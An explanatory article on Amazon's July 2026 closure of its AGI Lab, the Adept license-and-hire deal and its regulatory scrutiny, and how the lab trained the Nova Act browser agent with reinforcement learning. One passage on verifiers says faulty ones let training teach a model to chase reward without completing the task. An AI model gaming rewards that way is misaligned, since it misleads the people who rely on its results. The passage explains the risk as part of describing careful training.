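# Amazon's closure of its AGI Lab and its bet on one frontier model

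## What did Amazon close in July 2026, and what did it keep?

In July 2026 Amazon closed its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Lab, a San Francisco research group that worked on AI agents. The same week, it cut jobs in the AGI organization, the much larger division that builds its AI models and that included the lab. Days later Business Insider reported that Amazon was also winding down most of Nova, the family of models it had launched in December 2024. Amazon moved people and computing power to its Frontier Model Research team, which released its first model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026.

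Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other companies. It also sells access to AI models, some made by Amazon and many by other developers, so Amazon can make money from AI even when its own models are unremarkable. The July events could therefore mean either that Amazon was giving up on building top models or that it was dropping other work to focus on building one.

### Some basic terms

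A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can build many different products on. When Nova launched, Fortune (2024) described it as a portfolio of in-house foundation models for text, images and video. A *frontier model* is a foundation model at or near the best capability available at the time, so last year's frontier model may not be one today.

An *agent* is an AI system that uses software to carry out a task in many steps, such as booking a trip by clicking through a website, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text.

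Customers can use a model in two main ways: through a hosted service or by downloading it. *Bedrock* is the AWS service that runs models from Amazon and other developers on Amazon's machines, and Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon would offer Nova there. If a model has *open weights*, anyone can download, run and adapt its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Amazon released Ergo with open weights.

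### What "AGI" means at Amazon

The division's name has caused confusion. In the wider AI field, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses human intelligence in every area. Many news stories about the July cuts gave a similar definition, including KIRO 7's *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group* (2026). *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) also contrasted AGI, a "far-flung" technology with forecast dates from 2027 to 2040 and beyond, with the AI products that Amazon can sell to businesses now. Readers could easily conclude that Amazon had shut down a long-range search for human-level AI and kept its practical work.

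GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, noted in its story on the cuts that Amazon's AGI organization had always worked more on frontier models than on AGI as the industry understands the term. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, called it the "so-called AGI" team and gave its main product as the Nova models, whose development Prasad had overseen since 2023. Amazon's recruitment page told candidates for the organization that they could work on Nova or join the San Francisco lab, which it described as developing the groundwork for useful agents. Both kinds of work were meant to serve customers. The cuts were therefore cuts to Amazon's ordinary model-building business, and are weak evidence of what the company thinks about human-level AI.

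### From July 22 to July 28

The first news came on Wednesday, July 22, when Bensinger's *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group* (2026) reported for Reuters that the company had cut jobs in the AGI group that day. An Amazon spokesman confirmed the cuts when Reuters asked. Amazon did not identify the teams, so what is known about them comes from employees. People who worked under Adeeb Shanaa, the vice president for AGI data services, and Vishal Sharma, the vice president for AGI information, wrote on online forums that the cuts had reached them. Two days later, eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* (2026), drawing on posts that CNBC and Reuters had cited, added model customization, which adapts a model to a particular customer's needs, and post-training, in which developers shape how a model responds after its initial training.

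Posts by people who lost their jobs are decent evidence that the cuts were broad. Amazon cut people from at least four kinds of work in the AGI organization, none of which was the agent research it had set up the San Francisco lab to do. The people who posted are not a representative sample of everyone who lost a job, and their posts cannot show how deep the cuts went in any team.

Later that week, The Information, a technology publication, reported that Amazon was closing the lab's San Francisco site. A company spokesperson confirmed it to GeekWire, which described the closure as part of the layoffs already under way. Amazon confirmed the closure in the week of July 22, and The Next Web had covered it by July 24 in *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab*, so accounts that date it to August put it too late.

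Amazon founded the lab in December 2024 around several dozen people it hired from Adept, a startup that built agents, including Adept's chief executive, David Luan. The Information, as cited by GeekWire, reported that the group peaked at about 80 people and that more than a dozen of the Adept hires had since left. Luan was one of them, leaving in February 2026. It is unknown how many people still worked at the lab when it closed, though some accounts have mistakenly given the peak figure of 80 as the number who lost their places in July.

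On Tuesday, July 28, Business Insider reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Amazon had begun *deprecating* most of its main Nova models, including Premier, a high-end version. A deprecated model keeps running for existing customers, but its developer stops improving it and usually sets a date for shutting it off. Some Amazon staff called this status "KTLO", for "keep the lights on", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*. The same article reported that resources were moving to Frontier Model Research and that a new flagship model would arrive later in the year at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference.

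The evidence for this last step was weaker at the time than for the other two. Amazon confirmed the job cuts and the site closure on the record, but the Nova story came from Business Insider's unnamed sources. The outlets that carried it over the following days, such as The Decoder in *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* and PYMNTS in *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs*, were repeating that one report. Amazon's reply made the report more credible, because a spokesperson did not dispute it in *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, a Reuters story republished by Asharq Al-Awsat. The spokesperson said that Amazon keeps changing its range of models to suit customers, would go on supporting the Nova models they rely on, and was also investing in "the next generation of frontier model research".

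### Three groups, three outcomes

Much of the coverage ran together groups that Amazon treated quite differently.

| Group | What it does or did | Leader | Outcome in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI organization | Builds Amazon's foundation models; dates from 2023 | Rohit Prasad to the end of 2025, then Peter DeSantis | Lost an undisclosed number of jobs; continues |
| AGI Lab | Researched agents in San Francisco, inside the AGI organization; dates from December 2024 | David Luan to February 2026 | Closed |
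| Frontier Model Research | Builds a single frontier model | Pieter Abbeel | Continues, with more resources |

The Next Web's July 24 article mistook the closure of one agent lab for the end of Amazon's effort to build the smartest models. Its headline said Amazon had "quit a race it never led", and its opening described the lab as chasing human-level AI. The article later described the lab's job as making AI agents more useful to businesses, which is much closer to Amazon's own description.

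But Amazon was counting on a team outside the lab for its smartest model. When Amazon confirmed the closure to GeekWire, it also said that its frontier model research would continue under Abbeel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Abbeel had arrived in 2024, when Amazon licensed the technology of the robotics startup Covariant and hired its team. Within a week of its "quit" headline, The Next Web reported that Amazon had put its remaining effort behind one large model. It still called this a retreat, a word that an Amazon spokesperson rejected.

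The Next Web was wrong to use "quit" to describe Amazon's plans for frontier models, as the release of Ergo four months later confirmed. The word has some basis, because Amazon did reduce the range of models it develops and gave up a research site less than two years after opening it. Whether the concentrated effort could produce a model as good as its rivals' is a separate question.

Amazon also kept several products. GeekWire reported that Nova Act, a web browser agent from the San Francisco group, was still on sale through AWS and still used by customers. The Next Web reported that Amazon was keeping two of the newer Nova models, Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic, as well as Nova Forge, a service that lets customers build their own models on top of Nova. Business Insider thought the new frontier model might carry the Nova name, but the model did not.

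### What Amazon told the public and its staff

Amazon gave much the same statement to every outlet that asked on July 22 and 23. It said that building large models was still "one of the most important things we're working on". The company was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers", which meant "eliminating some roles within parts of our AGI organization". Even in the fullest version, printed by Millward, Amazon did not mention the San Francisco lab, agents or Nova, or say which initiatives mattered most. Only the later confirmations about the site and Abbeel's team, together with the Business Insider report, made clear what "sharpening our focus" meant.

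For employees in the United States, the statement set out terms:

- pay and benefits for 90 days
- help from an outside service in finding a new job
- access to transitional health benefits
- eligibility for a severance payment

It gave no terms for staff in other countries. The spokesperson told GeekWire that people at the San Francisco site could also look for other roles inside Amazon, with the company's support. Amazon made a similar offer in January 2026, giving affected staff in the United States 90 days to look for a new post within the company (Quartz, 2026).

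Amazon's January layoffs were much larger than the July cuts. The company cut about 16,000 corporate jobs that month, after 14,000 in October 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Even at its peak, the AGI Lab had a staff equal to half of one percent of the January total. Amazon also gave different reasons. In January Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of personnel, wrote of "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", which could apply to any office in the company. In July Amazon said that it was choosing between AI projects, and the cuts matter mainly for what they show about that choice.

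### Did the state notices give a number?

Amazon did not disclose how many people in the AGI organization lost their jobs, and KIRO 7 added that it had not confirmed where they were based. Federal and state Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) rules require employers to notify the authorities of large layoffs in advance, and the notices are public. Amazon filed several in the second half of 2026, but none gives a count for the AGI organization.

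Three layoff notices came out in Washington State, where Amazon has its headquarters, around the time of the AGI cuts. The earliest covered 57 jobs and became public in early July, but it can't have been for the AGI cuts, because GeekWire reported that Amazon had told those employees in May and early June, well before the cuts. The most recent, from November, covered about 95 jobs, which a company spokesperson confirmed were part of layoffs in the retail business (Bishop, 2026, *Filing*).

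That leaves the notice of August 31, which covered 121 jobs. Its timing does fit the July closure, since GeekWire reported that Amazon had notified the employees between July 1 and July 29. The largest group, 49 people in one Bellevue building, included applied scientists, a title that Amazon often gives to machine-learning researchers. The notice also covered a vice president of legal, a director of human resources, technical writers and 32 workers at a warehouse in Sumner. According to the breakdown by city in KIRO 7's *Amazon laying off 121 Washington employees in Seattle, Bellevue, and Sumner*, 89 of the jobs were outside Sumner. The notice could therefore include at most 89 AGI jobs, and given the mix of roles the real number must be lower.

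FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon lays off 121 employees from multiple WA locations* reported that 32 people would leave by October 2 and 66 by October 20. October 20 is exactly 90 days after July 22, and Amazon promised 90 days of pay to the staff it cut from the AGI organization. The 66 could therefore be the AGI layoffs in Washington, but they may include the 32 who leave by October 2, in which case only 34 people leave between the two dates. Other teams could also have given notice on July 22. GeekWire's account of the filing does not mention the AGI organization, and Amazon attributed the cuts to routine reviews by teams across the company. The dates support only a guess that some dozens of the people cut on July 22 worked in Washington.

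Even less is on record for the San Francisco lab. *US WARN layoff notices*, an independent compilation of state filings, lists Amazon's notices up to August 31, 2026, and shows none in California after January 30. California requires a notice when a covered site closes, but the rule covers only employers with 75 or more employees at one work site, according to the City of San Francisco's *Layoff Aversion Rapid Response* (2026). The lab peaked at about 80 people and then lost more than a dozen, so it could well have been below that threshold by July, in which case Amazon would not have had to file a notice. Or the compilation may have missed one.

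## How did Amazon take on Adept's team without buying the company?

In June 2024, Amazon hired most of Adept's staff, including its chief executive, David Luan, and paid to license the startup's technology. Adept's owners kept their shares, and the company continued with its remaining staff. Such deals are often called acqui-hires or reverse acqui-hires. In *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), the law firm Mintz described them as an increasingly common way for large technology companies to get scarce AI staff, often without a formal merger review.

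### What Adept was building

Luan, a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, founded Adept in 2022 with two researchers from Google, Niki Parmar and Ashish Vaswani. GeekWire reported that Parmar and Vaswani later left to start another company, Essential AI.

Adept wanted to train a model that could operate ordinary office software. In a press release, Adept (2023) called its main model, ACT-1, a "large text-to-actions model". A user would type a request in plain language, and the model would carry it out in the programs the user already had. *Amazon Onboards Adept* gives the example of a recruiter who asks the agent to find promising candidates on LinkedIn and copy their profiles into a Salesforce database. Adept's long-term aim was an "AI teammate" that could use every software tool.

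Investors put $65 million into Adept in early 2022 and another $350 million in March 2023. The venture capital firms General Catalyst and Spark Capital led the second round, and Microsoft and Nvidia also took part. The round reportedly valued Adept at $1 billion or more, though it had little to sell. Customers were still testing its product in June 2024, when Adept wrote that it had "happy beta customers" and had automated tasks of up to dozens of steps, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team*. Hu, Bensinger and Godoy wrote in Reuters's *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* that the startup had released some open-source models but "failed to launch successful commercial products".

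Adept was paying to train its own foundation models and could not continue without raising more money. Its blog post on the Amazon deal said that pursuing both general intelligence and a business product would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". Adept had already looked for alternatives, including talks with Meta and Microsoft, according to GeekWire. Ten days before the Amazon announcement, Fortune (2024) discussed whether Microsoft might do a license-and-hire deal with Adept.

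### Who moved and who stayed

Adept announced the deal on June 28, 2024. Rohit Prasad, who then ran Amazon's AGI organization, set out the details in a memo to staff, which Amazon gave to GeekWire. Luan joined Amazon with four other co-founders, Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. Luan would report to Prasad and lead a new team called AGI Autonomy, which would include most of the Adept hires. A few product designers went to Amazon's devices division instead. Prasad also put Luan in charge of an existing Amazon team that used foundation models to automate work.

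Published figures for how many people moved differ slightly. GeekWire counted around 100 Adept employees on LinkedIn, and Amazon said about 20 would stay, which would mean four fifths left. But US senators who wrote about the deal two weeks later quoted a report that "close to 66%" had gone to Amazon, and *Amazon Onboards Adept* also put the share at two thirds. The most likely explanation is that the LinkedIn count was too high. If the 20 who stayed were a third of the company, Adept had about 60 employees and about 40 moved.

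Amazon licensed Adept's agent technology, its family of multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and a few datasets. Adept still owned the technology and, because the license was non-exclusive, could license it to others. Prasad told staff that the license would "accelerate our roadmap for building digital agents that can automate software workflows".

Zach Brock, Adept's head of engineering, became chief executive, and Tim Weingarten stayed on as head of product. Adept was now a small software company that had lost most of its researchers. It gave up on building general intelligence and said it would "focus entirely on solutions that enable agentic AI", using the models, data and software it already had.

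### What Amazon paid

Amazon has not published a price. In July 2024 Hu and colleagues could not establish what the license cost or whether Adept's investors had received anything. *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back after Amazon hires* (Albergotti, 2024), published on August 2, gave the best account, citing people briefed on the matter. Adept would receive about $25 million, and its investors would get back roughly the $414 million they had put in. Amazon provided the money for the repayment but did not pay the investors directly. Adept's co-founders arranged the repayment, and some of the sources said Luan oversaw it.

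The two sums add up to about $440 million. That is only a rough guide to what Amazon spent, because Albergotti did not report a total and Adept may have used some of its own remaining cash to repay investors. It also excludes whatever Amazon paid the people it hired.

This was a poor result for the investors, who had valued Adept at more than $1 billion and got back less than half of that. "They need big returns, not refunds," Albergotti wrote, though he added that they could otherwise have lost everything.

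### How the money reaches investors

Amazon got Adept's team and the use of its technology without buying the company. In an ordinary purchase, the buyer pays shareholders for their shares and takes over the whole company, including its staff, contracts and debts.

| | Ordinary purchase | Amazon's deal with Adept |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer pays for | The company's shares | A license to its technology |
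| How investors get money | From the buyer, for their shares | Out of Amazon's payment, as arranged by the founders |
| How staff move | With the company | By leaving for new jobs at Amazon |
| Who owns the startup afterwards | The buyer | The same owners as before |
| Who owns the technology | The buyer | Adept |

Amazon's contracts with Adept are not public, but a regulator has described a similar set in detail. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, a startup that made a chatbot called Pi. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated, and the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists the parts of the deal:

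- job offers to individual Inflection employees
- a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property, for a fee
- a waiver, also for a fee, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring
- a larger line of credit from Microsoft to Inflection, with fewer limits on how Inflection could spend the money
- technical help for Inflection, for a limited time, from the people who had just left it

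The CMA removed the prices from the published text. According to the American Action Forum, a Washington policy research group, Microsoft paid $620 million for the license and $30 million for the promise not to sue, and Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

The license also protects the company hiring the team. Engineers who change jobs still know their old employer's code and models, and that employer may sue if they use this knowledge. Microsoft told the CMA that it took the license so the former Inflection staff could use their know-how without that risk, and that it did not want to own a second chatbot. Amazon likewise said its deal was not an acquisition because it was not interested in owning Adept's business and technology.

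Albergotti thought Amazon could have offered Adept's team jobs and paid the startup nothing, but that this would have been hard on the people it hired. Some of them may want to start another company one day, and they would then need investors who had not lost everything on the last one. On that view, Amazon made much of the payment so that Luan and his colleagues could leave on good terms. The size of the payment fits this view, since more than $400 million looks like a lot for the technology alone, given Albergotti's points that AI models quickly become obsolete and that Amazon would need much larger ones than Adept's.

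### Why not simply buy the company?

Luan defended the deal in an August 2025 interview with The Verge, quoted in TechCrunch's *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire*. He said he hoped people would remember him as "an AI research innovator rather than a deal structure innovator", but he thought it "perfectly rational" for companies such as Amazon to gather a critical mass of talent and computing power. He wanted to work on the four research problems he saw remaining on the way to AGI, rather than have Adept become a company that "only sells small models". He said each problem would need a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. Even a $10 billion cluster would have cost about 24 times as much as Adept had raised in total.

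This is a good argument for joining a very large company, but it does not explain why Amazon didn't buy Adept outright. An acquisition would have given Luan the same colleagues and the same access to computing power.

Amazon said it did not want the rest of Adept's business, which would explain why it did not buy the company. Albergotti found this plausible. He said that Adept had three assets (its people, its sales to businesses and its models) and that Amazon wanted only the people. Prasad's memo told staff that the technology would speed up Amazon's work, which complicates this account a little. Still, a company can want to use a technology without wanting to own it or run the business that goes with it.

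Critics think Amazon hired Adept's team instead of buying the company to avoid merger review. On July 11, 2024, Senators Ron Wyden, Peter Welch and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, which share enforcement of US competition law, to investigate. In the letter, published by Senator Wyden's office (2024), they argued that Amazon had hired the employees "and, in the process, effectively acquired the company", without the filing that a formal acquisition would have required. They also saw a conflict of interest in Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, which competed with Adept to build large general-purpose models.

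The structure saved Amazon time. The Adept employees had already started work when Amazon confirmed the deal, according to The Star's *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024), whereas companies that must notify regulators of a merger have to wait before completing it. The speed is weak evidence of Amazon's motive, though, because any company competing for AI researchers would want them to start quickly.

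Some people in the industry blamed the FTC for license-and-hire deals. Under Lina Khan, who chaired it until January 2025, the agency took a hard line on acquisitions by large technology companies, and Albergotti reported that such acquisitions had tapered off as a result. But license-and-hire deals got bigger after Khan left, which suggests that fear of her FTC wasn't the main reason for them. In 2025 Google agreed to a $2.4 billion deal with the coding startup Windsurf, and Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion one with the chip designer Groq. Companies may still have wanted to avoid review under a friendlier chair, or they may have had other reasons to prefer the structure, such as speed and not having to take on the rest of a business.

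### When US law requires notice

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before large mergers. The main threshold is based on the deal's value and is $133.9 million for 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The amount reported in the Adept deal is about three times that.

But value matters only if the deal is of a kind that the law covers. The law firm WilmerHale, in *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), lists three kinds of acquisition that can require notice:

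- voting shares
- assets
- a controlling interest in a business that is not a corporation, such as a partnership

Amazon could argue that it acquired none of these. Adept's shares did not change hands. Employees are not a company's assets, and they are free to resign and work elsewhere. Patents and model weights are assets, but under a non-exclusive license the startup still owns them and can license them to others. So on a literal reading, a buyer can get the team and the technology without acquiring anything it has to report.

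A federal rule limits this argument. If companies choose a structure to avoid filing, regulators must ignore the structure and apply the law to the substance of the deal, as Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) pointed out in a later letter to the two agencies. Proving why the companies chose it is difficult. If Amazon wanted only the people and a license, it had an ordinary business reason for the structure. An internal email recommending the structure because it needed no filing would suggest avoidance, but no such document from Amazon is public.

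The agencies can also investigate a deal that nobody had to report, and challenge it in court if they think it harms competition. A case over Adept would have been hard to win, because Adept had no successful product and customers lost little when its researchers left. The senators were more worried about what Adept might have become. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, made a broader version of their argument in January 2026. Citing a report from the previous month, he said that companies may hire talent simply to keep it from rivals, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". That does not fit what Amazon did in the first two years, when it gave Luan's group a laboratory and began selling an agent product the group had made.

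### The FTC's questions about Adept

In July 2024, Hu and colleagues reported that the FTC had asked Amazon for more details about the deal, in what they called an informal inquiry. Albergotti confirmed that the agency had sent a list of questions. The senators later said that their letter had prompted the inquiry. The reports came within days of the letter, but they do not give the FTC's reason for acting.

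No outcome of the inquiry has become public. Warren and colleagues mentioned it when they wrote to the agencies again in February 2026, but gave no result. GeekWire wrote that month only that the FTC had reportedly examined the deal. Hu and colleagues noted at the time that such inquiries do not necessarily lead to a formal investigation. The FTC may have decided that Amazon did nothing wrong, or it may have moved on to other work. Either way, there is now little to undo, since Luan and many of the other Adept hires have left Amazon and the lab has closed.

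### Did Microsoft's hiring count as a merger?

European regulators were more explicit, though they were discussing Microsoft and Inflection. The CMA opened its inquiry in July 2024 and decided the case on September 4. UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, and it need not be a legal company. A buyer has not taken over an enterprise if it acquires only "bare assets", such as equipment or individual workers that it could have found on the open market.

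Microsoft argued that it had done just that. The Inflection employees it hired had each resigned and accepted a job individually, while others had stayed or gone elsewhere. The offers did not depend on how many people accepted. Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology and could do what it liked with them, while the people Microsoft had hired were working on its own assistant, Copilot.

The CMA disagreed. It considered the team to be the core of any business that builds AI models or chatbots, because the technology goes out of date quickly without a skilled team to develop it. The group Microsoft hired had shared know-how and established projects, and could continue its plans for consumer AI under its new employer. Microsoft could not have assembled such a group by hiring the same number of engineers one at a time. The CMA concluded that hiring a team with the relevant know-how may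 count as a merger "even without further assets".

It then cleared the deal because losing Inflection as an independent competitor would make little difference. Pi had very few users in the UK and had struggled to keep them, and competitors could easily copy its most distinctive feature, a warm and emotionally aware style of conversation.

The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger. But the seven member states that had asked it to investigate withdrew their requests, according to Legal Era, and it took no decision. Microsoft responded that hiring talent "promotes competition and should not be treated as a merger". Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took up the case next. It had not previously thought that its merger powers covered direct hiring, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control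 in Germany* (2024), the authority announced that Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection. German law can apply to the purchase of a startup with small sales if the price is above €400 million, as it was here, and the startup has substantial operations in Germany. Pi had too few users there, so the authority dropped the case.

The Adept deal also looks a lot like a merger under the CMA's reasoning. Most of the team moved together under the same leader, with a license to the same models, and went on building agents. Amazon could reply that a third of the staff stayed and that Adept also went on building agents. The argument might never have mattered in Europe, because Adept had only test customers. It would probably have failed the German test of local operations, and it was unlikely to have had a significant share of any UK market.

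### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In Europe, the main change was in how cases reach the European Commission. WilmerHale reported that in August 2025 the outgoing head of the Commission's competition department was encouraging member states to refer to it license-and-hire deals that were too small to fall under the usual EU rules.

On January 16, 2026, Andrew Ferguson, Khan's successor as FTC chair, said the agency was beginning to examine acqui-hires "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He ruled out a single rule for all such deals but said new guidance might be needed.

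In March the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comments on the merger filing system. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), they wrote that they had seen more unreported deals with "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". Some combined a license with an acqui-hire and left the startup existing but unable to compete. The agencies were considering changes to the filing form and the HSR regulations to cover acqui-hires and some non-exclusive licenses. If they require notice of such licenses, a company could no longer avoid filing just by leaving the technology with the startup.

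The comment period closed on May 26. In an interview published on June 18 by MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, Ferguson said the FTC was still "actively studying whether the tools we have are sufficient". He said the agency had become better at finding these deals before they closed, which matters because a completed deal is hard to reverse. He also told companies that they no longer needed such structures, since he would not hold up a legal deal. He doubted that many AI companies were buying startups to shut them down. With so much competition among model developers, he thought they more likely wanted the technology for their own products.

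## What did the AGI Lab build?

The AGI Lab's main product was the browser agent Nova Act. The lab also published technical posts on how to train such agents and released some open-source tools.

In the lab's founding statement, David Luan and Pieter Abbeel said the lab would make long-term, risky research bets on agents that could act in both "the digital and physical worlds", correct their own mistakes and work out what a user wanted. They wrote that Amazon wanted to hire a few dozen people, some of them from physics, mathematics or quantitative finance, to join the former Adept team, and planned to keep the lab small so that each researcher would have more computing power.

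In practice the lab concentrated on software. A staff member said at Amazon's 2025 re:Invent conference that it started with the browser because so much work passes through websites (transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). There is little public record of work on the physical side. Amazon Science's *Amazon AGI Lab* (2026) lists ten items from the lab between December 2025 and May 2026, and none is about robots.

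### Learning by trying

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers can turn it into an agent by training it to copy examples of people using software, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The lab bet that copying would not be enough and wanted to add *reinforcement learning* (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds. Training then makes the successful actions more likely.

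In the talk *From RL to IRL*, Mishra (2026), one of the lab's researchers, explained when RL has the advantage over learning from demonstrations. Tasks are often easy to write, while good demonstrations are expensive to collect. There may also be many correct routes to the same result, and a model that has seen only a few may learn only those. If the reward depends only on the result, the model can find its own route.

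### How Nova Act uses a web page

Older automation scripts specify every step in code, so they tend to break when a website changes. Nova Act works from the screen, as a person does. AWS's *Amazon Nova Act*, a technical description from December 2025, sets out the process:

1. A developer chooses a starting page and describes the task in plain English.
2. Software on the developer's side takes a screenshot and sends it, with the request, to Amazon's service.
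3. The model writes out some reasoning and proposes an action, such as clicking a button or typing in a box.
4. Safety filters check the proposed action.
5. The developer's software carries out the action using Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers.
6. The software takes a new screenshot and the process repeats until the model concludes that the task is complete.

AWS's *What is Nova Act* calls each cycle of looking and acting a *step*.

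A screenshot leaves out whatever is further down the page, so in the lab's training runs the agent also received information from the document object model (DOM), the browser's internal description of the page. This information could also be incomplete. In one of Mishra's examples, the label marking a button as an advertisement was part of an image, so the DOM information the agent received did not include it.

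Judging whether an action worked is even harder. A menu can show a new choice before the website's server has registered it. During training, a separate program can check the simulated site's database to see what happened. On a customer's live website, the agent usually has only the page as evidence, and the model itself decides when to stop.

### Splitting a task into small commands

Developers can make up for some of this by giving Nova Act less to do at once. They write an ordinary program in the Python language and call the agent with a command, `act()`, whenever they need it. Amazon's *Nova Act SDK*, the guide for developers, advises against asking for a hotel, a rental car and a lunch reservation in one request. If the agent struggles, Amazon suggests separate commands along these lines:

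- search for hotels in Houston for two adults on the chosen dates
- sort the results by customer review
- book the first hotel at $100 or less and return its address
- book a restaurant near that address
- find the nearest car rental company and open its website
- rent a small car for the same dates

The program stores the hotel's address and inserts it into later commands, so the model doesn't have to retain it. It can also check the result of one command before starting the next. For example, a developer can ask whether the user is logged in and require a yes-or-no answer in a fixed format. Amazon recommends that code, not the model, type passwords. The program can also pause so a person can approve a purchase or take over the browser to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block bots).

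Amazon says Nova Act is most reliable on tasks of fewer than 30 steps. A single command is limited to 30 steps by default and 100 at most. This approach leaves much of the planning to the developer. When Amazon announced the first version in March 2025, it gave organizing a wedding as an example of what it hoped agents would eventually do, but said that agents given such broad goals still needed constant supervision.

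### Practice on simulated websites

An untrained agent can do damage on the open web, for instance by deleting data or buying things. Websites also change, so steps that once worked may later fail. The lab therefore trained its agents in *gyms*, simulated websites that it could reset after each attempt. Its staff said at re:Invent that they had built hundreds of gyms. These covered dozens of kinds of application and thousands of tasks, according to Amazon Science's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* (January 2026). Amazon Science's *How agentic AI helps heal the systems we can’t replace* (2026) says some gyms were copies of the outdated systems that still handle payments, flights and insurance claims.

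Each task comes with a *verifier*, a program that decides whether the agent succeeded. If the task is to send an email, the verifier checks that the database contains exactly one new email and that no unrelated record has changed. Clicking "send" is not enough. The agent gets its reward only if it made the required changes and no forbidden ones. A faulty verifier is dangerous because training will teach the model to do whatever earns the reward, whether or not that completes the task.

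Nova Act ran on a customized version of Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's smaller models. Amazon fine-tuned this version on human-annotated examples and then trained it with reinforcement learning. *Building AI agents that actually work*, the lab's post on the general release in December 2025, attributed much of the system's reliability to training the model together with the software that controls the browser. Amazon gave no comparison with a model trained separately from that software, so it is hard to tell how much the joint training contributed.

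In April 2026 the lab published *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL*, a more detailed account of its methods. Three of the problems it covers show why this kind of training is difficult.

The first is choosing tasks of the right difficulty. If the model always fails a task, or always succeeds, its attempts all earn the same reward and it has no difference to learn from. The lab's software tracked recent success rates and favored tasks that the model completed about 30% to 70% of the time. This range keeps the variance of the reward high. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. It is highest at 50%, and at 30% or 70% it is still 84% of that maximum.

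Long tasks create a second problem, because an attempt can run to hundreds of steps with a single reward at the end. If the agent makes its only mistake at step 80 and training discourages the whole attempt, it also discourages the 79 good actions before it. Amazon suggested giving partial credit for reaching milestones and adjusting the calculation so that long failed attempts do not outweigh everything else.

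The third problem is numerical. Large training systems usually have one program that runs the model through tasks and another that updates it, and tiny differences in arithmetic can lead the two to assign different probabilities to the same output. These differences multiply, so if one program's probability is 0.1% higher for each of 1,000 pieces of text, its probability for the whole attempt is 2.7 times the other's. The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each attempt by the ratio between the two probabilities. A few attempts can then get very large weights, so Amazon recommended capping the weights, which makes training more stable but slightly biased.

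### Reasoning inside a web page

The lab also found that a model could solve a problem in plain text but fail at the same problem on a web page. Amazon's *Portable Reasoning*, also from April 2026, describes putting questions from standard academic tests into simple web pages, where the model had to read the question, click on a box and type the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was high in text but fell sharply on the page. The model tended to describe the box it was about to fill in without working out the answer.

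The researchers then used RL to train the model on a few thousand mathematics questions in this format, rewarding only correct submissions. The gap shrank sharply. Scores also rose on web-page versions of questions about history, law and medicine, which this training had not included. That suggests the model had become better at reasoning while using a web page in general, not just at mathematics.

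Training on text also seemed to help with web tasks. In its April account of its methods, the lab reported that extra training on mathematics and coding, with no web tasks, improved results on its internal web tests. In one example, a model without this training kept scrolling in search of customer reviews and gave up, while the trained model found them in the marketing menu. Both findings come from Amazon's tests of its own models, and an outside team would need the same models and gyms to repeat them.

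### The March 2025 scores

Amazon released Nova Act as a research preview on March 31, 2025, with scores on three public benchmarks. Amazon's own team ran all the tests, including those of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's computer-using agent (CUA).

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web Text | Use a text element on the screen | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
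| ScreenSpot Web Icon | Use a visual element, such as an icon | 87.9% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| GroundUI Web | Use various elements of web pages | 80.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Amazon described these results as "best-in-class", but Nova Act came last of the three models on GroundUI Web. It led on the other two benchmarks by 2.5 to 7.3 percentage points. The team prompted all the models with "click on" followed by the element. It said that other wordings had not helped the rivals, but that further work on the prompts might.

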